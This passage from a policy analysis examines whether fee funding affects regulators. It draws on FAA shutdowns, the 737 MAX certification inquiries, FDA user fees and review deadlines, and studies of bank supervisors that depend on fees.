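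Based on the 2018–19 shutdown, Viola estimated that approvals of training courses and flight simulators might take six to nine months to recover. Accident investigators did little during that shutdown and spent years on the resulting backlog, but they kept working during the 2025 shutdown.

### Prices, politics and reserves

EASA's funding shortfalls have developed slowly. In 2006 and again in 2023, its fees were too low to cover its costs, and it foresaw the shortfall from its accounts. A collapse in the market did less harm than either pricing error, though the simple theory of fees suggests it would do more. Congress protected the FAA's budget when ticket tax revenue collapsed in 2020, but the agency had to stop much of its certification work in 2018 and 2025, even though people were flying normally and paying those taxes.

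Even in the worst case, other causes can delay an applicant far more than shutdowns do. The FAA approved the 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of the MAX, on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The two most recent long shutdowns lasted about eleven weeks in total, roughly 2 percent of that time. Even if each had caused a delay three times its own length, they would account for only about 6 percent. The FAA (2026) attributes the length of the review to complex technical issues, including flight controls and crew alerting, and to the design changes and further tests it required. The agency has reason to describe its own slowness as thoroughness, but the aircraft's design did change during the review.

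None of these episodes shows an authority approving a weaker design because it was short of money. But they would be unlikely to reveal such a case, because a shutdown stops decisions and a rushed finding might go unnoticed for years.

The 2025 shutdown showed how much depends on who can release money in an emergency. The trust fund had about $4.8 billion in uncommitted reserves, and airline passengers were still paying into it, but the FAA did not have permission to spend the money. Six weeks of the Aircraft Certification Service costs about $44 million, less than 1 percent of that reserve. A Senate bill supported by GAMA, the Aviation Funding Stability Act of 2025, would let the agency draw on the fund during a shutdown to keep its air traffic and safety operations going. The deal that ended the shutdown funded the FAA only until 30 January 2026, and Congress later passed an appropriation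 for the full year.

EASA's board faces no such obstacle, but its reserve is limited. If fee income fell 15 percent from its 2026 level, as much as it did in 2020, the €37.6 million carried into the year would cover the loss for about seventeen months. If fee income fell by half, the reserve would last about five months. After that, EASA would need more money from the EU budget, as it did in 2006, and the EU's legislators would have to agree to it.

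## What auditors and accident inquiries found about staffing, delay and dependence

Auditors and accident investigators can read an authority's emails and interview its engineers, so they learn things about certification that do not appear in budgets. They have repeatedly found that the FAA had too few specialists and relied heavily on manufacturers. Most of their complaints concern the number and skills of the agency's staff. These findings alone do not establish whether the source of the FAA's money contributed to the problems.

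### Shortages of staff and skills at the FAA

In its latest findings on certification, GAO reported that the FAA had not certified any crewed electric aircraft by March 2026, although it had been evaluating applications for electric propulsion since 2018. AIN (2026) reports that the FAA had 23 such projects. Only two, the air taxis of Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation, had received the special airworthiness criteria they need before certification.

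GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026) draws on interviews with FAA officials and 30 manufacturers, airports and other interested parties. Those outside the FAA complained that it had too few experts in electric propulsion and that its process was not standardised enough. FAA officials replied that they had hired propulsion engineers and moved experienced people to work on new technologies. The sample was not representative, and manufacturers waiting for certificates have an interest in calling the agency understaffed. But GAO also found that the FAA's East and West Certification Branches were eight staff short between them, according to AIN.

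Eight missing staff is a small number in a service of about 1,300, but their absence could still delay several projects if they were specialists, as in Corvane's ten-month wait for a lightning expert. Money would help fill such gaps, but it would not supply the missing rules for electric designs. The FAA is assessing those designs case by case while it considers dedicated standards, and part of the work on standards was waiting for appointments to an advisory committee.

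The FAA may also not know exactly which skills it lacks. Flying's *GAO Questions the FAA Office of Aviation Safety’s Workforce Oversight* describes an earlier audit that found the agency did not regularly reassess the competence of its engineers and inspectors after hiring them. Engineers and inspectors fill 64 percent of the Aviation Safety jobs funded by the Operations account, according to the FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026). In 2021 GAO recommended that the FAA quantify its skill gaps in every critical occupation, and it was still urging the agency to do so in 2026. An agency that doesn't know its skill gaps will have as much trouble deciding whom to hire with fee income as justifying a larger appropriation.

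In February 2026 the Transportation Department's Inspector General published an audit of how the FAA oversees maintenance at United Airlines. The audit found the FAA's travel budget, inspector numbers and workforce planning all insufficient, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that inspectors sometimes examined the airline's work "virtually" because the FAA lacked the staff or the travel money to send them. United responded that it had long argued for giving the FAA the resources it needs.

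The following month Mitch Behm, the deputy inspector general, prepared testimony for a House hearing on the same shortages. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that they made it hard for the FAA to complete all required inspections and retain institutional knowledge. This evidence concerns airlines in service rather than new designs, but it shows an appropriated budget running short for general oversight, which fee-funded authorities would in theory neglect. The auditors objected to the size of the travel budget, which a larger appropriation could have fixed as well as a fee.

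The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts several weaknesses that audits had found before they became important in the Boeing case. In November 2011 the Inspector General reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the rules on companies with delegated powers, and that some offices did not deal effectively with designees who performed poorly. In 2015 the same office found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to decide how many people it needed to supervise these companies. FAA staff often caught paperwork errors instead of problems that could endanger an aircraft.

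That same year, two years before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, GAO reported a disagreement about delegation. Industry representatives wanted the agency to delegate more, while unions said it already had too few inspectors and engineers to oversee the existing designees.

### Forty-five people to oversee Boeing

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had assumed pilots would deal with any malfunction, although most pilots did not know the software existed.

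The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including the EU's, to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The resulting report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA's separate office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's delegated organisation. The Inspector General later counted 42 FAA staff, including 23 engineers, but the imbalance was much the same.

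The engineers had to examine the parts of each project that the FAA had kept for itself and also supervise the designees' work on the rest. If each of the 24 engineers worked 1,600 hours a year and spent half of that time on supervision, together they would have had about 13 hours a year for each person in Boeing's organisation. The office assigned two technical staff to each of the five aircraft families it covered, and some of those staff were new engineers with little certification experience.

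The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32 percent). By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87 percent), according to Inspector General figures cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA first kept the safety documents for MCAS and later delegated them too.

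Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the international reviewers wrote that a high level of it need not compromise safety if the authority stays sufficiently involved. In this case, they concluded that a shortage of resources "may have contributed" to the FAA assigning too few specialists. They also believed that the design of MCAS would probably have been safer if the agency had been involved in certifying it.

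Some of the failure had little to do with staff numbers. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft but did not update the certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw the company. FAA test pilots elsewhere in Seattle knew of the change because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not pass it on. A bigger office might have asked more questions, but it would still have needed someone to tell it that the software had changed.

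The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA review the office's staffing so that a lack of experienced engineers would not limit what work it could keep rather than delegate. It also called for more experts in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, because the FAA had very few on its certification staff. None of its 12 main recommendations concerns where the FAA's money should come from.

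Doubling the number of engineers from 24 to 48 would cost about $5.8 million a year, assuming each costs $240,000 including overheads. That is 1.5 percent of the Aircraft Certification Service's 2026 budget, or 0.03 percent of Boeing's gross profit of nearly $20 billion in 2018. Congress could have appropriated the money, or Boeing could have paid it as a fee. Either way, the FAA would have needed years to turn recruits into experts, and the reviewers worried that training existing newcomers was already taking up senior engineers' time.

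### Pressure on Boeing's staff and deference by FAA managers

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. In their report, the committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing for the design and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". They attributed much of the pressure to hurry to competition from Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing wanted to keep the MAX on schedule, cut costs and avoid slowing its production line.

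That pressure affected the designees, who were supposed to act for the FAA. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 percent of the designees who answered had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The international reviewers also found signs of undue pressure.

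Designees raised some concerns inside Boeing. In 2016 one asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, as it later did in both accidents. Boeing decided that the software broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, but nobody told the FAA. Several designees also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The designees did not report the result, and no rule required them to.

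The committee also described cases in which FAA managers rejected their own specialists' advice and sided with Boeing. Two of the three cases below concern the 787, an earlier Boeing airliner.

| Subject | Specialists' position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium batteries on the 787 | An FAA engineer proposed a steel container to hold any fire | Managers left the decision to Boeing's designees, who accepted batteries without one. The FAA required a container after two battery incidents in January 2013 |
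| Rudder cable on the 737 MAX | At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected that engine debris could damage it | Managers accepted Boeing's design, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 |
| Lightning protection on the 787 | The FAA's Boeing office refused on 22 February 2019 to let Boeing remove copper foil from the wings | Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision on 1 March |

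FAA managers have the right to overrule specialists, who can be wrong. The battery case is the strongest of the three because the FAA eventually adopted what its engineer had proposed. The lightning case is notable for its speed, since seven days left little time for new tests, although Boeing may have offered better arguments in its appeal. Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before it had the FAA's approval, so a refusal would have been expensive.

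A survey of FAA safety staff, carried out by the research organisation MITRE between October 2019 and February 2020, suggests that the problem went beyond these cases. In the Aircraft Certification Service, 56 percent of respondents believed that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee wrote that manufacturers "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". But 71 percent of respondents across the safety organisation said their immediate manager supported safety, so the distrust was mainly of senior leaders.

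Only about a quarter of the 7,147 staff answered the survey, and those with grievances may have been more likely to do so. Of the respondents, 52 percent did not believe the organisation had enough resources and people dedicated to safety. Even if every employee who did not respond was satisfied, that group would still make up 13 percent of the workforce, or more than 900 people.

The committee's staff called the FAA's behaviour regulatory capture. Moss and Carpenter's standard for that term requires influence to occur "consistently or repeatedly". Several cases on two aircraft over about a decade come closer to meeting it than one bad certificate would. But the staff selected cases that had gone wrong, and they did not report how often FAA managers had backed their specialists against Boeing. They also examined only Boeing's delegated organisation, so their evidence cannot show whether the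 FAA was easier on Boeing than on a small manufacturer with a similar problem.

A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation was less critical. It asked a range of experts whether the MAX would have received closer scrutiny as a new type instead of an amendment to an old one. All of them said no, though a Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft later told a Senate committee that this was "utterly incorrect". The special committee did agree that the FAA should look more closely at the combined effect of several design changes on the crew.

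### How the FAA came to depend on Boeing without charging it

The FAA charged Boeing no fee for certifying the MAX, so it would have lost no income by refusing the aircraft. Both inquiries still found that the agency had come to rely on Boeing, so that reliance must have had causes other than fee income.

The FAA depended on Boeing for knowledge of the aircraft. Its engineers learned about MCAS from Boeing's documents, but the description was scattered among several of them. A summary of the possible hazards reached the agency too late to influence the design. Some of the FAA's engineers did not know enough about the relevant parts of the MAX to make up for this, since noticing what a document leaves out is more likely with specialist experience.

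Delegation widened the gap. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited by the Inspector General. Engineers who no longer make the findings gradually lose the knowledge needed to check them. The FAA also changed how Boeing's designees were chosen. It had appointed them individually and stayed in regular contact with each, but between 2005 and 2009 it moved to a system in which Boeing appointed them and managed their contact with the agency. This saved the FAA administrative work but made it harder for a worried Boeing engineer to reach the right person.

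Dismissing a bad designee was slow even under the old system. In one case the FAA became concerned about a designee's work in 1997 but did not end the appointment until January 2001. A company that supplies most of the people doing the work is hard to replace at short notice, whatever the authority's legal powers.

In 2012 Congress strengthened these ties by passing a law that required the FAA to work with industry on problems in the certification process. The agency set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegated organisation. Following the committee's recommendations, the FAA planned to improve and expand delegation. It then reorganised the Aircraft Certification Service, partly to make approvals faster and more predictable. In February 2017 three unions warned that the plan would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification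 by 60 percent.

The reorganisation took effect four months after the FAA approved the MAX, so it did not cause the failures in that project. But it does show how an industry can obtain a more accommodating regulator through the legislature, as Stigler's theory predicts, and Boeing did not need to threaten to withhold a fee to get one.

This history shows that an authority can become dependent on a manufacturer without taking its money, but not that fees are harmless. If Boeing had also been paying a large part of the FAA's budget, managers might have had another reason to give way. But a fee that rose with Boeing's workload might have paid for enough engineers to keep more of the MAX project inside the agency. The inquiries support the view that a shortage of public money can increase dependence, because an authority with too few staff has to rely on employees of the company it is checking.

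### What Congress changed in 2020 and 2024

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. It also lets the FAA approve a manufacturer's choice of designees and penalise supervisors who interfere with them. The Act authorised money for recruiting certification specialists, but Congress must still appropriate it each year.

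These measures respond directly to what went wrong with MCAS. A manufacturer that withheld a test result like the ten-second response would now take a greater legal risk. But manufacturers still pay the designees, and the FAA's engineers have more work because the agency must vet designees and read the additional disclosures as well as check designs.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 covers the agency's organisation and workforce, among other things. It orders 36 GAO studies, including the one on electric aircraft, and requires the FAA to carry out various GAO recommendations. The FAA has been slow to act on earlier audits, and 50 GAO recommendations to it remain open, including some on certifying small aircraft and other aviation products.

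Congress treated the failure as a problem of delegation, disclosure and staffing. Both acts kept the existing source of funding and did not make Boeing pay for its certificates.

### What Europe's auditors examined

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, has examined a different kind of dependence at EASA, conflicts of interest. *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU Agencies* (2012) covered EASA and the EU agencies for medicines, food safety and chemicals, and concluded that none of the four managed such conflicts adequately. EASA did worst in one respect, because it had no conflict-of-interest policy or procedures of its own.

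Such rules matter because aviation authorities recruit from the industry they regulate. Without them, an engineer who had helped design a fuel system at a manufacturer could join EASA and check the same system. The engineer might be fair, but EASA would have had no reliable way to spot the conflict and give the file to someone else. This risk comes from hiring people with industry experience, so an authority funded entirely by taxpayers would face it too.

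The four agencies were also funded differently. The medicines agency got most of its money from drug company fees, while the food agency relied on the EU budget. The auditors judged that these two had the most advanced rules on conflicts of interest and that EASA, which also depended heavily on fees, had the least developed. Four agencies are too few to show whether fee funding makes an agency careless about its independence, but this ranking doesn't support the idea.

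The auditors assessed policies and procedures and did not try to judge whether EASA's engineers had reached the right technical conclusions. They did not report that a fee had affected a certificate, but an audit of this scope was very unlikely to find such a case. The same limit applies to the yearly audits of EASA's accounts and to Parliament's discharge decisions, which concern the agency's finances and management.

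To find out, an inquiry would need the kind of evidence that the House committee obtained from the FAA and Boeing: internal emails, staff surveys and records of managers overruling specialists. The evidence about the FAA is far richer partly because of two disasters, so this difference does not show that EASA has behaved better.

The fee-funded EASA certified the same flawed MAX design as the tax-funded FAA, which is a reason for caution when comparing the two funding models. During its review, EASA had recommended that Boeing submit an analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aeroplane. Boeing had prepared such an analysis but kept it as an internal document, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

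### Why approval dates reveal so little

The Boeing 787 appears to offer a simple test of whether fees make EASA faster than the FAA at approving aircraft, because both authorities certified it. Boeing announced the two approvals on the same day, 26 August 2011.

The FAA led the project and EASA validated the result, so EASA could finish at almost the same time even if a full review of its own would have taken far longer. Comparing their finish dates therefore mostly measures how well the authorities coordinated, rather than how fast each one worked.

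Redesigns also delay approval by both authorities, regardless of how they are funded. Spending many hours on certification does not guarantee a good result. Boeing's chief engineer for the 787 said that the FAA's certification had taken 200,000 hours, which would cost €69 million at EASA's 2026 hourly rate. Sixteen months after approving the aircraft, the FAA grounded it because of two battery incidents.

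Even the length of a single project can depend on which application date is used. Certification of the 737 MAX took slightly longer than the FAA's normal range for an amended certificate if counted from January 2012, the application date given earlier. The Joint Authorities Technical Review dates the application to 30 June 2012, which makes the project four years and eight months long, within the normal range.

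EASA became less willing to follow the FAA's lead on the MAX after the crashes. In March 2017 it had approved the aircraft within weeks of the FAA. After the accidents, the EU grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and EASA pressed for design changes because it was concerned that the aircraft had no third sensor to measure the angle of the airflow. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. EASA depended on fees throughout, so its funding cannot explain this change. The crashes had given it good reason to check more of the work itself.

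## What statistical studies of other fee-funded regulators found

EASA and the FAA are only two authorities, and they differ in much more than their funding. Economists have more data on fee-funded regulators in other industries. Congress introduced fees for the review of new medicines in 1992, so researchers could compare hundreds of drugs approved before and after the change. Thousands of American banks pay their supervisors fees that vary from bank to bank. None of this research is about aircraft, but its samples are large enough to test the predictions about capacity and leniency statistically.

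### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Before 1992, the FDA reviewed new drugs without industry fees. Reviews took more than 29 months on average, and other countries approved 70 percent of new medicines first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug companies pay fees, and in return the FDA hires more reviewers and commits to deciding most applications by a deadline. Its goal became to act on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six.

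The FDA also meets the deadline if it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies that stand in the way of approval.

Fees paid for 7 percent of the FDA's drug review programme in fiscal year 1993 and 75 percent in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts the share at 77 percent of $1.76 billion. EASA also expects 77 percent of its new revenue to come from fees in 2026.

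The FDA charged $100,000 for a full application in 1993 and about $4.3 million in 2025, judging by the $293 million it collected that year on the equivalent of 68 full applications. Companies also pay a yearly fee of roughly $400,000 for each approved product. These yearly fees are meant to supply 80 percent of the total, which steadies the FDA's income in much the same way as EASA's. In 2024, application fees were 25 percent below the estimate, but total collections missed their target by only 0.12 percent.

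The FDA loses almost no fee revenue by refusing a particular drug. The company owes the application fee on submission, whatever the decision. Approval starts a yearly fee, but the FDA sets its rates to raise a total set by a legal formula, so one more paying product mainly lowers the next year's rate for everyone else. In the earlier model of refusal, r (the share of a loss that the authority can recover from other payers) is therefore close to 1.

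The formula also corrects shortfalls sooner than EASA's rules do. The FDA must hold a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks of operating costs and adjust its fees if the reserve falls outside that range. In 2024 it forecast a reserve of only 9.8 weeks, so it added $5 million to the next year's fees. After its recent deficits, EASA had to wait for the Commission to adopt new rates.

Another part of the formula raises revenue when the FDA forecasts a lasting increase in applications. This puts the capacity argument for fees into law, but extra revenue does not guarantee extra staff. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the FDA's main drug centre had filled one of the four reviewer posts created through this adjustment.

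### Who negotiates the terms

No single drug company has much financial leverage over the FDA, but the industry as a whole has more, because the fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry negotiate the performance goals, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency could not collect most of the money that pays its reviewers. BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association, notes that in past cycles layoff notices for thousands of them were prepared because the deadline was approaching.

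The FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a record of the latest talks, lists 57 meetings with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three with patient groups and other outsiders over about the same period. Many of the industry meetings dealt with technical matters such as the timing of factory inspections, and according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, discussions of fees exclude policy. Even so, the companies that pay the fees have far more opportunity than patients to influence how the agency spends its reviewers' time.

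Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told POGO, a watchdog organisation, that the system had tilted the FDA towards protecting industry's interests. David Kessler, the former commissioner who helped establish the fees, thought they had strengthened the agency on balance but warned that "subtle biases" could arise.

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The two sides have finished negotiating, and in August 2026 the FDA published the proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called the deal the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it and to provide for less hiring.

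Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the main terms. The FDA could postpone a deadline once, by three months, while a company fixes problems found in a factory inspection. An outside assessor would examine why the agency misses deadlines or turns down applications that it later approves. Separate changes to the law would halve the application fee for companies that run an early clinical trial in the United States and reserve the small-business waiver for American firms. Those two changes would use fees as a tool of industrial policy, as EASA already does to some extent by favouring small manufacturers.

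Patient and consumer groups asked whether the FDA would publish the proposed changes to the law along with the commitments, and the agency agreed only to consider it. The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027. After the midterm elections, an FDA official said the results would probably not affect renewal of the user fees, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

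### Why reviews became faster

The average FDA drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The economist Mary Olson estimates that reviews became 50 percent faster. But review times were already falling before 1992, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the fees.

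*Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) examined approval times across all drugs and within classes of treatment. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), a working paper by the same four researchers, explains the method in more detail. The researchers used 662 approvals of new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient that the FDA had not approved before) from 1979 to 2002. Review times had been falling by 2 percent a year. The decline accelerated by 6 to 7 percentage points a year under the first fee law and by 3 to 4 points under the second, which began in 1997.

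If a drug needed a 30-month review in 1992, a similar drug five years later would have needed about 27 months at the old rate of improvement, and about 19 months with the extra 6.5 points a year.

The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued without the fees, but Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) give a reason to doubt this. They studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and related the length of each review to the number of FDA staff and the characteristics of the company. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. Staffing had already been rising for about five years when the fees began, as HealthDay reports, so reviews might have sped up further without them.

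The estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 additional staff cannot hold indefinitely, because 1,000 more staff would then have cut 33 months from a review that took less than that on average. It is also a correlation from a period when the agency changed in other ways. But it fits the evidence from aviation, where the FAA's shortage of specialists mattered more to applicants than where the specialists' salaries came from.

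If Carpenter and colleagues are right, an appropriation large enough to hire the same engineers would speed up certification about as much as fees would. The case for fees then depends on whether the legislature would have provided the money. Congress had increased FDA staffing somewhat before 1992, but nobody can know whether it would have paid for the growth that followed. In 2025 the drug review programme used the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff, and appropriations covered less than a quarter of its cost.

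### Whether the speed was worth it

Faster reviews bring good drugs to patients sooner but might let through more harmful ones. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh that benefit against the possible harm.

They first estimated how much later each drug would have arrived without the fee law. They then used sales data to value the time gained, for 284 drugs in the working paper. They subtracted each manufacturer's fees from the extra profit it made by launching earlier. Patients also benefited, by an amount that depends on how much of the drug's value the manufacturer could capture in its price. The total gain was between $14 billion and $31 billion, of which companies received $7 billion to $11 billion.

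To compare this with harm to health, the researchers converted the money into years of life, estimating a gain of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. For the harm, they assumed that the fee law was to blame for every safety withdrawal of a drug submitted under it and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. This gave a loss of about 56,000 life-years, which they called an extreme upper bound.

The result is less certain than the gap between those numbers suggests. The published gains correspond to a value of $100,000 for a year of life, but the working paper gives a plausible range of $100,000 to $300,000. At a higher value, the same sum of money represents fewer years of life.

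| Value of a year of life | Years gained, from $14 billion | Years gained, from $31 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100,000 | 140,000 | 310,000 |
| $200,000 | 70,000 | 155,000 |
| $300,000 | 47,000 | 103,000 |

At the top of the range, the lower estimate of the benefit falls below the 56,000 years lost.

The estimate of harm may also be far too low. It relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA, and these miss many of the people a drug harms. Much of the uncertainty comes from the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They cited a national fatality rate of 44 percent for such cases. If that rate applied to the lower number and each death took away ten years of life, Vioxx alone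 would have caused the loss of about 387,000 life-years, more than the highest estimate of the life-years gained from the fee law.

A senior FDA official dismissed the estimate as the product of a mathematical model and its assumptions. The estimate also doesn't show that the fee law caused those deaths, because a slower review might have approved Vioxx too. In that case, the law would have caused only the harm done during the months by which it sped up the approval. The case does show that one very bad decision can outweigh years of faster good ones, as the 737 MAX showed for aircraft.

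Philipson and colleagues also looked for a change in safety and found none. The FDA or the manufacturer eventually withdrew about 2 to 3 percent of drugs, both before and after 1992. But with outcomes this rare, a study can easily miss a real change. If there were 300 drugs in each period and the withdrawal rate doubled from 2.5 to 5 percent, the difference would probably not be significant by the usual statistical test. An aviation authority approves far fewer new types than the FDA approves drugs, and fatal design flaws are rarer still, so a similar test on aircraft would have almost no chance of detecting a change.

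Other researchers studied reports of serious side effects, which are more common than drug withdrawals. In 2008 Olson linked shorter reviews to more of these reports, while Grabowski and Wang found no such link.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The strongest evidence of harm concerns deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined whether the deadlines had changed the timing of approvals and the drugs' later performance. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used the approval times of all new molecular entities that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004.

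MM+M reports that since 1993 the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before their deadlines. Of these, 14 percent later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the 216 drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved near their deadlines were 5.5 times as likely to be withdrawn and 4.4 times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). Both multiples are imprecise, and the study's 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

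Unlike the before-and-after studies, this comparison rules out the existence of fees as the reason drugs approved near the deadline did worse, because the FDA reviewed all 313 drugs under the fee law. Carpenter and his co-authors suspected the deadline itself. A reviewer with an unanswered question in month nine has to drop it, send the company a refusal letter, or miss the goal. In a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, they argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews equally efficient without the extra risk.

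Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review, so more of them are approved near the deadline. Those drugs would then have been riskier whenever the FDA approved them. This explanation is less likely because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those must also have been difficult to review. But it can't be ruled out, because the FDA did not assign approval dates at random.

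Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, who worked for the FDA, replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified the timing of some approvals. When they analyzed the data with corrected dates, the association was no longer statistically significant. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reran their analysis in response and maintained that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems, although the difference was smaller.

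A handful of drugs could make that much difference. The percentages imply about 14 troubled drugs in the first group and six in the second. If five of the 14 belonged in the second group, the rates would become 10 percent and 5 percent, and the difference would shrink from nearly fivefold to twofold.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this was because deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. The 2012 results make the original finding more credible, but although the other three authors were new, Carpenter worked on both studies, so a replication by an unconnected team would carry more weight.

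Legally, deadlines and fees are separate. Congress could set deadlines for an agency funded entirely by taxes, and an authority can charge fees without committing to deadlines. In practice, companies that pay fees tend to ask for something in return, and faster decisions are the obvious request. When drug companies agreed to pay fees to the FDA in 1992, they got deadlines in return.

Manufacturers have not obtained binding time limits in exchange for the fees they pay EASA, and EASA's income does not depend on meeting a decision date. The finding about deadlines therefore doesn't apply to EASA's present fees, although it would become relevant if manufacturers won such limits in exchange for the next fee increase. Pressure from a manufacturer's production schedule might have a similar effect, as it did on Boeing's designees, but that pressure exists under either funding system. The finding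 is also a reason for caution about any plan to give AI testers a fixed number of weeks.

### Banks that can change supervisor

Theory predicts more leniency in banking than in drug regulation, because a bank that changes its charter pays its fees to a different supervisor, while a drug company cannot take its application to another American agency.

*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014), by Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela, tests the effect of fees by using kinks in bank supervisors' fee schedules. For example, if a supervisor charges $150 for each extra million dollars of assets up to $1 billion and $100 beyond that, a bank's fee grows more slowly once the bank passes $1 billion. Nothing else about banks should change at exactly that size, so if their risk-taking changes there, the fee is the likely reason. Comparing banks that pay more with banks that pay less would not isolate the effect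 of the fee, because the ones that pay more are bigger and differ in many other ways.

Kisin and Manela found that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees. These banks borrowed more relative to their capital and held riskier assets. The study is the most direct statistical evidence that fees can make a regulator more lenient, and its design is better than that of any study available for aviation. But Kisin and Manela inferred leniency from how banks behaved, and their result depends on the assumption that no other rule changed at the asset sizes where the fee rates changed.

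The best-known case is Washington Mutual. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2011 that the bank supplied 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies between 2004 and 2008, but the office did not force the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office. The bank's share of the office's revenue was close to the 11 percent that the hypothetical large manufacturer would pay EASA. So a payer can matter while supplying far less than 40 percent of a regulator's income, at least where it can change supervisors, as the large mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the same office in 2007.

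Marcelo Rezende, in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), found that banks that changed supervisors by switching charters received better ratings afterward than similar banks did. The banks that switched also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, which suggests that their new supervisors had been too generous.

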